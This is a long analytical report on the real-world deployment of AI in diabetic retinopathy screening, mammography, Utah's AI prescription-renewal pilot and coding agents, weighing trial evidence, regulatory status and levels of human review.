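Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses, which can reveal why a tool is hard to use but not how often its diagnoses are wrong. The Thai findings therefore don't show that Google's algorithm was less accurate than IDx's. IDx's operators had standard training, equipment that the company installed, and eye drops that it supplied. An ordinary clinic may lack these, so the operators' 96.1% success rate is evidence about clinics with that support.

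A prospective study later tested Google's software on new patients as they came for screening. On one measure of accuracy, the software and the human readers both scored about 95%. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, considers its evidence on feasibility and the delivery of care more valuable than the accuracy figures. The commentary still lists some expected advantages as open questions, such as whether patients are more likely to follow up a referral they get on the spot.

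### From the laboratory to ordinary use

IDx-DR's clearance has an exact date, but the test has at least five plausible dates of arrival.

| Stage | Date | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on stored images | 2016 | Patients and clinic staff |
| Demonstration in primary care | January to July 2017 | Permission to sell |
| Clearance | 11 April 2018 | A dedicated billing code |
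| Dedicated billing code | 1 January 2021 | Widespread use |
| Common use | Not by June 2023 | Probably more than 99% of recommended examinations |

A forecaster who predicted in 2017 that an AI system would be diagnosing American patients without a doctor's review within two years could fairly claim success based on the clearance. But anyone who took the clearance as a reason to plan for fewer eye specialists would have been badly wrong. The useful measures for planning the number of specialists are the share of eligible patients who complete the test each year and the share of referred patients who then see a specialist.

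## AI in breast screening and radiology

LumineticsCore is on a public list of AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA has authorised for sale in the United States. After the update of 4 September 2026, the list had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). It had 1,524 at the end of March. The list shows how many products companies may sell. It doesn't show whether hospitals use them or whether a doctor checks the results, though RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* calls it a barometer for the sector.

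### What the FDA's list leaves out

According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, the list gives the date of the FDA's decision on each device, the submission number, the device and company names, the review panel and a product code. It doesn't record how many hospitals use the device, how many scans they use it on, or how much humans supervise it. A product that no hospital has bought counts as much as one that thousands use, although the insurance claims Wu and colleagues studied showed that use can be uneven.

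The listed devices also do very different jobs. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that 58 of the 211 devices added in July 2025 shared one product code, for automated image processing. Such software might sharpen a scan or outline an organ, but a radiologist still makes the diagnosis. LumineticsCore, which makes the diagnosis itself, also counts as one entry. GE HealthCare (130), Siemens Healthineers (95) and Philips (58) have the most clearances, and all three make scanners. Some AI therefore comes as a feature of a new machine, and the radiologists may never have chosen it.

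Surveys come closer to measuring use. Poon and colleagues (2025) surveyed 43 American health systems in the autumn of 2024, and 90% had at least partly deployed AI for imaging. The European Society of Radiology surveyed 572 respondents the same year, and 48% said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018. The two figures are compatible because a health system counts as a user if one department runs one tool, even if most of its radiologists never open it. Both surveys are two years old, and radiologists interested in AI may have been more likely to answer the European one. Neither survey measured the share of scans that AI helped to read.

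### Where AI can enter the reading of a mammogram

Breast screening is a good place to look for that share because public programmes record who reads each scan. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If either sees something suspicious, colleagues usually discuss the case before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. Programmes can add software to this process in several ways, only some of which reduce the number of readings radiologists do.

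| Role of the AI | What happens | Radiologists who read each scan |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | Software marks suspicious areas or warns a radiologist who has passed a scan as normal | Two |
| Third reader | Software can send a scan for discussion even if both radiologists passed it | Two |
| Triage | A risk score decides how many radiologists read the scan | One for most scans, two for the riskiest |
| Second reader | Software replaces one of the two radiologists | One |
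| Sole reader of low-risk scans | Software alone passes the scan as normal | None for low-risk scans |

Only the last arrangement resembles a driverless car. The others are supervised deployment, since a person reads every scan. They also save radiologists less work outside Europe. In the United States, for example, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove.

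### MASAI, a randomised trial of triage

The strongest evidence on triage comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were to display only after their own reading. They were to recall any woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the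 finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000, compared with 5.0 in the other group, an increase of 29%. The number of false alarms (recalls minus cancers) was almost the same, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other.

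A screening programme can find more cancers without preventing any harm, so the trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that test.

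The same paper gives a higher sensitivity for AI-supported reading, 80.5% against 73.8%, counting interval cancers as the ones that screening missed. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Leaving chance aside, the other 65 or so would have come to light after the follow-up ended, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is *overdiagnosis*. It raises measured sensitivity even though it harms the patient, who may have surgery for nothing.

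A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests real benefit. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because overdiagnosed cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast. Hernström and colleagues make a better argument from the *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. These made up 23 of the 76 extra cases, but the lowest-grade kind, which is the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. The next screening round could help to settle the matter, because if AI only found the cancers earlier, the women screened with it should have fewer left to find.

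Because assignment was random, the groups differed, apart from chance, only in how radiologists read the images, so MASAI gives good evidence that this reading rule caused the extra detections. But 16 radiologists did all the reading, with one AI product and one model of mammography machine, and they followed a rule that the researchers had written. In the terms used here, MASAI was a large pilot in a working screening service. A health ministry can't use it to predict what radiologists will do with the software when nobody assigns it to them.

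### PRAIM, where radiologists could ignore the software

The German study PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 and analysed 461,818 of them. The sites used a commercial product, Vara MG, and 119 radiologists decided for each scan whether to open it.

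Two radiologists still read every examination, with the AI only as an aid. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal. A separate "safety net" warned radiologists when they had marked a highly suspicious examination as normal. They saw this warning in 2,233 examinations and changed their minds in 1,077. Doctors then found 204 cancers among those women, about an eighth of all cancers in the AI group.

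Both radiologists used the software for 23% of the women, only one used it for 33%, and neither used it for 44%. Radiologists therefore used it for about 40% of readings, even though it was installed and ready.

Some radiologists also used Vara's viewer only for the scans tagged as normal and switched to their old software for the rest. They did this because Vara's viewer at first lacked a feature for enlarging all four images at once, and because their markings did not carry over well between programs when they met to discuss a case. As a result, scans more likely to show cancer ended up disproportionately in the comparison group, and Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their planned analysis.

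The replacement method estimates how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the AI on a scan with a given tag. It then gives the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI, and this correction made a large difference.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
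| Recalls, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The corrected gain in detection has a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect, where it found almost none. The correction is probably sound, and the result agrees with MASAI. But the correction more than doubles the apparent gain in detection and turns a large rise in recalls into a slight fall, so PRAIM's conclusions depend on a statistical model much more than MASAI's do. Vara also had a stake in the outcome, since its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, is one of the paper's authors.

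MASAI gives the better estimate of how AI affects cancer detection, but PRAIM provides the evidence about deployment. Its sites used mammography machines from five manufacturers, the vendor updated the product ten times during the study, and radiologists could ignore the AI. Some radiologists saved it for the easy scans, which a trial with fixed rules for using the AI could not have revealed. However, the vendor gave the sites training and live monitoring, which a later customer might not get.

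PRAIM is also used to support claims about AI reading scans alone, which it did not test. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The software would have missed 20 cancers in the AI group that radiologists found. Vara's *PRAIM*, the company's own account, says detection improved "even without a radiologist reviewing those" scans, although radiologists reviewed them all in the study. The calculation is encouraging, but it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as they did before, and they may read differently if they know the easy cases have been removed. It also lacks data on interval cancers.

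### What national programmes had adopted by late 2026

Vara reports that its AI is integrated into 40% of Germany's national screening centres and processes more than 80,000 mammograms a month. Neither number measures how often radiologists look at the results. During PRAIM, the software analysed every woman's scan, including those of the 201,079 women whose radiologists both worked without it, so a count of processed mammograms would have included them all. Germany's binding national guideline required two radiologists to read each examination, so the AI had been widely installed without replacing either radiologist's reading.

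Sweden's regions run its health care, and several have introduced AI-supported mammography, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. They use it to sort scans into single or double reading, as MASAI did. This changes radiologists' work more than the German arrangement does, even if fewer clinics take part.

The United Kingdom was still testing AI in breast screening. On 4 February 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care (2025) announced that nearly 700,000 women would take part in a trial called EDITH at 30 sites. The University of Cambridge announced the start in Cambridgeshire, the first area to take part, on 23 November 2026, more than 21 months later. The government's announcement therefore does not mark when AI entered British breast screening.

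ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), the trial's registration, describes three arms. Clinics are assigned to one of them day by day:

- Two people read each scan, as now.
- One person reads the scan and the AI acts as second reader.
- The AI scores the scan first, after which one person reads it if the risk is low and two if it is high.

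At least one person reads each scan in all three arms, and people settle any disagreement. The trial's designers consider one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful improvement, a figure they took from MASAI, and will tolerate at most two additional recalls per 1,000.

EDITH is a pilot, and a success would not by itself change the national rule. 张 (2026) notes in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Chinese news report on the launch, that the health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows AI-assisted reading to be as safe and effective as current practice. Under the registered plan, the first women would join in May 2026 and the last in November 2028. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) now gives three years from the launch, which would end in late 2029. Counting interval cancers will take more than three further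 years. A nationwide British switch to single reading before 2029 is therefore unlikely, however well the software performs.

Ireland was at an earlier stage. In October 2026 its health service said only that it was "exploring" the technology because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, the staff who take the images (The Irish Times, *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening*, 2026).

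The answer to a question such as "Will the NHS use AI in breast screening by the end of 2026?" depends on these differences. It is yes if a trial on real patients counts, because AI can now affect who reads a woman's scan in Cambridge, but no if the question means routine practice. A question about radiologists' workload should count the human readings per scan.

### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

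In 2016, long before any of these trials, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." In this well-known forecast, he said it was obvious that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would read images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. His advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if AI that reads images better would also eliminate their jobs.

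Hinton's forecast about reading images was nearly right for mammograms. Healthcare in Europe reports that a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, recruited 55,581 women from April 2021 to June 2022 to test whether AI could replace one of two radiologists. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, AI alone performed on par with two radiologists. It was performing at that level at about the time Hinton's five years ran out. However, radiologists discussed the scans that the AI flagged, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so people still made the final decision on recalls. Screening mammography is also an unusually narrow task, with one main question and a standard set of images. A radiologist on a hospital shift may have to interpret a chest scan, an injured knee and a suspected stroke, and the mammogram results don't show whether AI would have matched radiologists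 on that work by 2021.

The implied forecast about jobs was wrong. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI heavily, had more than 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census found that the United Kingdom had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. In its response to EDITH's launch, *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the college warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

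A rough calculation supports the college. About 2.1 million British women attend screening each year, which means some 4.2 million readings. If the whole country adopted MASAI's rule and readings fell by 44%, radiologists and other expert readers would do about 1.85 million fewer. In PRAIM, a reading took an average of 39 seconds for a scan tagged as normal and 67 seconds for any other, or about 51 seconds overall. At that speed the saving is around 26,000 hours a year, or roughly 16 full-time staff. British readers may well be slower than the German radiologists, and the calculation leaves out breaks and administration. Even if the true saving were three times as large, it would equal about 50 full-time staff in a country with several thousand radiologists.

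A 44% cut in the work of reading scans can leave demand for radiologists almost unchanged, because they also carry out biopsies, examine women recalled from screening, and discuss cases with surgeons. Demand for scans has also grown, and cheaper reading might increase it further. In most arrangements health services have tried, the rules still require a person to read each scan, so better software cannot replace that person until the rules change.

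Hinton's advice had another weakness, which would have mattered even if his forecast of AI's ability had been right. Training a radiologist takes about five years, so hospitals that stopped in 2016 would have begun to run short of new specialists in about 2021. By then AI would have needed to do most of the job, with regulators' permission and in ordinary hospitals. If it had arrived late, the hospitals would have needed another five years to train replacements, which would have been much worse than having trained too many radiologists.

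In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that the 2016 remark had been too broad, that it was meant to cover only image analysis, and that it was wrong about timing but not direction. Hinton now predicts that AI and radiologists together will interpret most medical images within a few years, making radiologists more efficient. MASAI supports this for mammograms. The revision is fair, but it corrects only the forecast about reading images, which was the more accurate half of the 2016 remark. Greater efficiency could mean fewer radiologists or more scans, and since 2016 it has meant more scans.

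## Medical advice and prescription renewal without device clearance

Most AI products in radiology had clearance before hospitals used them widely, but chatbots that answer health questions have come into wide use without it. In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, as Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* By October 2025 one health chatbot, made by the American company Doctronic, had handled more than 14 million chats.

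That figure comes from the company's proposal to the state of Utah, which is included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It covers conversations since September 2023, or roughly 18,000 a day. Doctronic also says it serves "tens of thousands of people daily". Neither number shows how many different people use the chatbot, because the service is anonymous by default and someone who returns ten times may look like ten users. Each conversation also counts equally, whether it is about a cold or chest pain and whether or not the user acts on the answer.

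OpenEvidence, a fast-growing start-up, helps doctors find answers to questions about diagnosis and treatment, according to Lohr's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026). Utah officials list it among the benefits of AI "available now" in *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board. Usage figures for such a tool need the same care, because a count of registered doctors overstates reliance if many sign up and rarely return, and a few heavy users can account for most of the questions.

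### Why these products can avoid device law

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. This *intended use* depends mainly on what the maker claims about the product, for example in advertising, and much less on what customers do with it. A company that sells a chatbot for general use can therefore argue that it isn't selling a device, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. The argument is weaker for a chatbot sold as a health assistant. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to terms such as "AI doctor" because they may mislead patients. Such terms are also evidence of what the seller intends.

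The law also exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. An app that suggests an earlier bedtime qualifies, but one that diagnoses sleep disorders does not. On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on such *general wellness products*. It will not focus its oversight on products that measure blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation if they meet certain conditions, according to The National Law Review.

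Tools for doctors can use a different exemption, for *clinical decision support* software, if they meet four criteria. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The table applies the criteria to a program that estimates a patient's future heart risk for a doctor, and to Doctronic's prescription renewal system once it no longer waits for a doctor's approval.

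| Criterion | Heart-risk program | Doctronic's renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | Met: it uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results | Probably met: patients photograph a pill bottle or label |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one | Met: the doctor receives the estimate | Not met: the software authorises the renewal |
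| Lets the professional check the reasons, so that they need not rely mainly on the software | Met if the program shows how it reached the estimate | Not met: no doctor decides before the renewal takes effect |

The heart-risk program is one of the FDA's examples. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that the program would become a regulated device if it used unvalidated inputs or predicted an imminent event. The third criterion also excludes consumer chatbots because they advise patients, so their makers have to rely on intended use or the wellness exemption.

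The FDA revised its clinical decision support guidance on the same day as its wellness policy. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a doctor more than one option. The agency now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate" or change its interpretation of the statute. Such software may therefore still legally be a device, and the agency could resume enforcement without new legislation.

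According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the agency also dropped two considerations from its account of the third criterion: how urgently the doctor must decide, and *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI.

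None of this clearly covers Doctronic's renewals. The company's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Their argument has some force because doctors renew prescriptions, but doctors also diagnose retinopathy, and IDx still sought the FDA's permission for software that makes that diagnosis alone. Public Citizen cites several legal scholars who think autonomous prescribing systems are probably devices.

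### What Utah waived

Utah announced its pilot with Doctronic on 6 January 2026 too. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the country's first state-approved programme to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

The legal basis is a contract that Utah and Doctronic signed in October 2025. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, may suspend particular rules so that a company can test a product. Utah agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's software renews a prescription, and it relaxed some requirements for remote care. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals.

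The waiver doesn't cover Doctronic's general health chatbot, limit an injured patient's right to sue, or override federal law, so the company must still get any FDA permission it needs. The waiver lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The announcement came about two and a half months after signing.

A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. The software also checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new one or change the dose. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) gives the fee as $4.

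The contract lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives, vitamins, and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It excludes controlled substances. These limits resemble an operational design domain. The software must pass cases outside its guidelines to a doctor.

### When the doctor stops checking first

The contract reduces doctors' review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review of the AI's renewal decisions |
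|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Supervised deployment ends with the 250th patient. Doctors would still review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but possibly after the patient had taken the medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

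The count alone may not trigger the change. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each new phase. The contract requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the software, among other things, but sets no pass mark. California similarly sets a minimum mileage for driverless cars to move to the next phase, but officials don't treat reaching it as sufficient proof of safety.

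By the rule of three, 250 patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 1,200 serious errors. If the next 1,000 patients also had none, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or 240 serious errors a year. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, doctors would have to check about 30,000 cases and find no serious errors.

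The limits on the error rate for individual drugs are much weaker, because the contract counts patients across the whole list of drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. If ten of the first 250 patients took a particular blood thinner and all ten renewals were sound, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 26%. Patients who renew several prescriptions add evidence, but renewals for the same patient are not independent of each other.

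Random checks in the third phase would be slow to reveal a rare problem. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one serious error among them, checking a random 5% would have a 46% chance of including at least one of a year's 12 errors, and checking 10% would have a 72% chance. The reviewing doctor would also have to recognise the error.

### Results from the first phase

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The figures below are based on percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare and in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

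| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
| – first doctor wanted more information, second approved | about 43 |
| – neither doctor approved | about 22 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| – doctor considered it overcautious | 87 |

The state can fairly call the system cautious, since it did not handle 87 requests that a doctor thought it could have. But the 22 renewals that neither doctor approved matter more for safety, because in the second phase they would reach the pharmacy before anyone objected. They are not necessarily mistakes, since the doctors may have wanted a recent laboratory result that would have been normal.

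The software's success rate is 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor approved it, and 91% on the first doctor's verdict alone. The higher figure favors the software, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned and might have objected to some of the other 655 too. Both doctors also relied on information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about.

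About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate in cases where doctors and the software disagreed. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

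Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Either it had served fewer than 250 patients, at most a little over one a day, or the state had kept doctors reviewing renewals beyond the planned 250. In both cases, the supervised renewal service was far smaller than the company's chatbot, which gives health advice to tens of thousands of people a day without such review.

The delay also matters for forecasts. A forecasting question that relied on the phrase "autonomous AI" in the state's January announcement could have resolved Yes that month, while one about renewals that take effect without a doctor's approval would still have been unresolved in August.

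### Objections from doctors and the replies

In a letter of 20 April, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses, side effects and other medicines change. The American Medical Association has raised similar concerns. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their histories or circumstances have often changed.

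State officials refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer to the charge that the pilot was dangerous in April, but it doesn't address the later phases, when a doctor would no longer have to approve each renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued in May, makes a stronger case. It compares the software with ordinary care, in which a covering doctor may approve a queue of refills with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states can also supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. The office adds that refusing renewals can harm patients, citing an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder,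 makes the same point and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription.

The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness and dispensing data contain no blood tests. It still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, because a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. It also reasoned that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. That reasoning is doubtful, because the same memorandum mentions blood tests relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring current lab results before the software renews certain blood thinners. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and one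 drug has since come off the list, according to Utah's later slides.

Critics also say the state asked for evidence too late. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. That study demonstrated diagnosis of new complaints, which is weak evidence that the software can judge whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug they have taken for years.

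The American College of Physicians (2026) wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any renewal goes ahead without a doctor. It argues that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and that evaluators should look for significant problems the software missed. The pilot could supply some of this evidence, and the state's office says nobody can yet say with confidence how safe the system is. But that uncertainty is a reason to collect more data under supervision, which doesn't require starting the second phase.

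Another dispute is over who is responsible for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, notes that courts have not settled whether the company would bear a doctor's usual responsibility.

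Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, and Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Either change would make the first 250 cases less relevant, since they tested a more cautious system on a shorter list of drugs. The contract doesn't require Doctronic to start a new count after either change.

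## Coding agents, from benchmark scores to merged code

Programmers were reviewing and approving each other's work long before AI produced any of it. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, someone who wants to change a shared program opens a *pull request* showing the proposed edits. The project's *maintainers*, who are responsible for the program, can ask for revisions, refuse the edits, or *merge* them into the program. A *coding agent* is an AI system that does the work leading up to that decision. If a user asks it to fix a broken export button, it searches the code, edits files, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and it may open the pull request itself. Older assistants only suggested the next few lines as a person typed.

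For a coding agent, the merge is comparable to the moment in Utah's pilot when a prescription reaches the pharmacy and the renewal takes effect. An agent can become famous well before then. A benchmark result (a score on a fixed set of test problems), a staged video, a research preview and general availability usually come before teams routinely use the agent in *production*, meaning on software that their customers rely on.

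### Devin and the release labels

Cognition, an American start-up, announced Devin on 12 March 2024. Wu (2024) described it in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* as an agent that could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". The Daily Star's *Meet Devin, the AI software engineer* relayed the company's claims that Devin had passed practical interviews at AI companies and completed paid jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) stated that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system working without hints. Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, where it resolved 79 of 570 problems.

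Few outsiders could check any of this, because Cognition gave access only to people it picked from a waiting list, so the best-known early check relied on the company's own footage. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork video step by step. The customer had asked how to run an image-recognition model on a rented server, but Devin did not deliver those instructions, and some of the errors it fixed on screen were in code it had written itself. Cognition had chosen both the job and what counted as finishing it, so the video was a demonstration even though the customer's request was real.

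Devin became generally available on 10 December 2024, with subscriptions for engineering teams starting at $500 a month. In January 2025 three researchers at Answer.AI, a small laboratory, published the results of 20 tasks they had given it. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. With so few tasks, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. More seriously, the researchers could not predict which tasks would work, and Devin failed at some that resembled its earlier successes. Teams could therefore buy access to Devin before they could rely on it to produce working code.

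Anthropic and OpenAI moved from preview to general release faster.

| Agent | First outside access | General availability | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin (Cognition) | 12 March 2024, by waiting list | 10 December 2024 | 9 months |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025, "limited research preview" | 22 May 2025 | 3 months |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 16 May 2025, "research preview" | 6 October 2025 | Almost 5 months |

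Anthropic said it wanted to learn from its research preview how developers used Claude Code, which makes the preview a pilot. OpenAI also called Codex a research preview, but anyone who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT's Pro plan could use it immediately. Codex was generally available in the ordinary sense almost five months before OpenAI said so, and programmers were already using it during that time. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that Codex created more than 400,000 pull requests in two months.

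With general availability, OpenAI added administrator controls, a connection to the workplace chat service Slack and a toolkit for building Codex into other software, all of which matter to a company deciding whether to rely on it. But a forecast that resolves on "general availability" is about the terms on which a product is sold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI used the label to guarantee that any particular share of the code would be correct, and when it first launched Codex, OpenAI told users to check all of the code before running it.

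### How SWE-bench scores a fix

The creators of SWE-bench collected old bug reports from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python, each with a human fix that the project had merged. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of edits. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, as Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains:

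- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug has gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else.

The patch counts as a success only if it passes every test in both sets. Most developers reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 problems that human programmers screened before OpenAI published it in August 2024.

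Automatic scoring takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but tests cover only what somebody thought to test. A patch can pass them all and still do things a maintainer would object to, such as duplicating an existing function, ignoring the project's conventions or breaking a feature that has no test.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review patches and say whether they would merge them (METR, 2026). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

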